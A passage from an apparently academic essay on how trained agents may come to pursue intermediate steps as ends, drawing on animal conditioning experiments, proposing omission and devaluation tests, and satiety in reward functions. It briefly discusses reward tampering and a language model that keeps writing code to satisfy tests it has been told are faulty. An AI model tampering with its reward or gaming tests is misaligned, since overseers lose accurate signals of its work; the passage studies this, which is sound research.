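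Part of this disagreement comes from the word "reward", which can mean the signal that changes the agent or the thing the agent is trying to get. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that these are different things in people, and that a reward signal is evidence of how good something is, as a retinal image is evidence of how far away an object is. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, although the taste has not changed. On this view, a rational agent would not tamper with its own reward signal, because that would only produce misleading evidence. This is an account of how a mind could work, and it provides little evidence about whether ordinary training produces such a mind.

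#### How people may acquire new ends

Rigoli makes a related proposal about people. Each person starts with some innate rewards, such as food, and conditioned reinforcement adds others. When the person plans, the stored value of a conditioned reinforcer counts as part of the reward function, so the reinforcer becomes a goal in itself. Rigoli suggests that this evolved because it simplifies decisions. A person who values a useful step for itself does not have to work out each time where it leads.

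Steps further from the reward may become more independent of it. In an experiment by Robert Rescorla that Rigoli describes, animals learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light. After the food had lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. The tone had never come directly before food, so the animals may have had no link between the two that would make the tone lose its value along with the food. Nobody has yet tested whether animals would also work to hear such a tone.

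This suggests that a long chain of intermediate steps could leave an animal, or an agent that learns in a similar way, with aims only loosely connected to the original reward. Rigoli extends the idea to human values such as respect for tradition, but calls this extension speculative.

If Rigoli is right, the human reward function mixes means with ends, as Marklund and colleagues warn a reward function can. People sometimes keep pursuing a means for its own sake, as when someone goes on saving money with no plan to spend it. But a conditioned reinforcer usually loses its effect when the reward stops coming, which lets people give up the means in a way the agent on the ladder could not.

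### Omission and devaluation tests for agents

The experiments on grids, coins and keys did not include omission or devaluation tests like those used with animals. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin but did not change its value. Khabibullaev and Dandekar removed the bonus when they tested their agents, but the agents were no longer learning and could not detect its removal.

Experimenters could easily run an omission test on an artificial agent. They would train it to pick up a key and open a chest, then continue the training in levels where the chest is already open and touching the key locks it. An ordinary agent learns how much reward each action brings, so it should learn to leave the key alone, like the simulated pigeons that had no built-in push towards the light. If an agent kept touching the key long after a comparison agent had learned to avoid it, the training would be failing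 to correct some part of its policy.

For a devaluation test, the experimenters would train the agent further in levels with chests but no keys, where opening a chest loses points. They would then stop its learning and put the keys back. An agent that looks ahead from the key to the chest should ignore the keys, while one that relies on a stored value for keys should still collect them.

Neural networks make the result harder to interpret, because the same internal connections are involved in many behaviours. Training an agent to avoid chests might change how it responds to keys, even if the agent infers nothing about keys from what it learned about chests. Researchers would need, for comparison, a second agent that received the same amount of extra training on something unrelated.

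An experimenter could also tell a language model that what counts as success has changed. For example, suppose a model has learned to write programs that pass a set of tests, and the experimenter tells it that the tests are faulty and nobody will use them. If the model kept writing programs to suit the tests, that would be some evidence that passing them had become an aim in itself. But the model might have misunderstood or disbelieved what it was told, so the experimenter would need to check separately that it could explain what had changed.

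### Where the comparison with animals fails

Pigeons and rats seem to have an evolved tendency to approach and handle signs of food. An ordinary artificial agent has no such tendency unless its designers add one, so it approaches a state only because training rewarded doing so, or rewarded something similar. A trained agent that goes to a useless key and a rat that gnaws a lever may therefore have little in common beyond how we describe their behavior.

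Language models are a partial exception, because they learn from human writing before they receive any rewards and may pick up tendencies from it. But these would be tendencies to write what people write, which is very different from an animal's inherited way of getting food.

An animal keeps learning while it responds, so its interest in a cue can fade when the reward stops. Many AI systems, however, stop learning from rewards once their developers release them. Such a system may repeat a useless action indefinitely, and the repetition would not be evidence of how strongly it had learned to value the action.

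The most important difference between animals and artificial agents may be that animals have bodies whose needs change. A rat that is full of pellets loses some of its interest in the lever, and a rat short of sodium can suddenly want a lever it has always avoided. Most reward functions assign a state the same reward however often the agent visits it.

A simple form of satiety would have kept the agent in the three-state example from staying at the instrumental goal for ever. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives that goal a reward of 5, but the reward halves with every further step the agent stays there. Staying for ever would now earn 10 in total, an average of almost nothing per step. The agent would do best to stay for three steps, collecting 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and then move on to the terminal goal. Its true average reward would be 0.93 per step, close to the best possible 0.97, even with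 the designer's mistake uncorrected.
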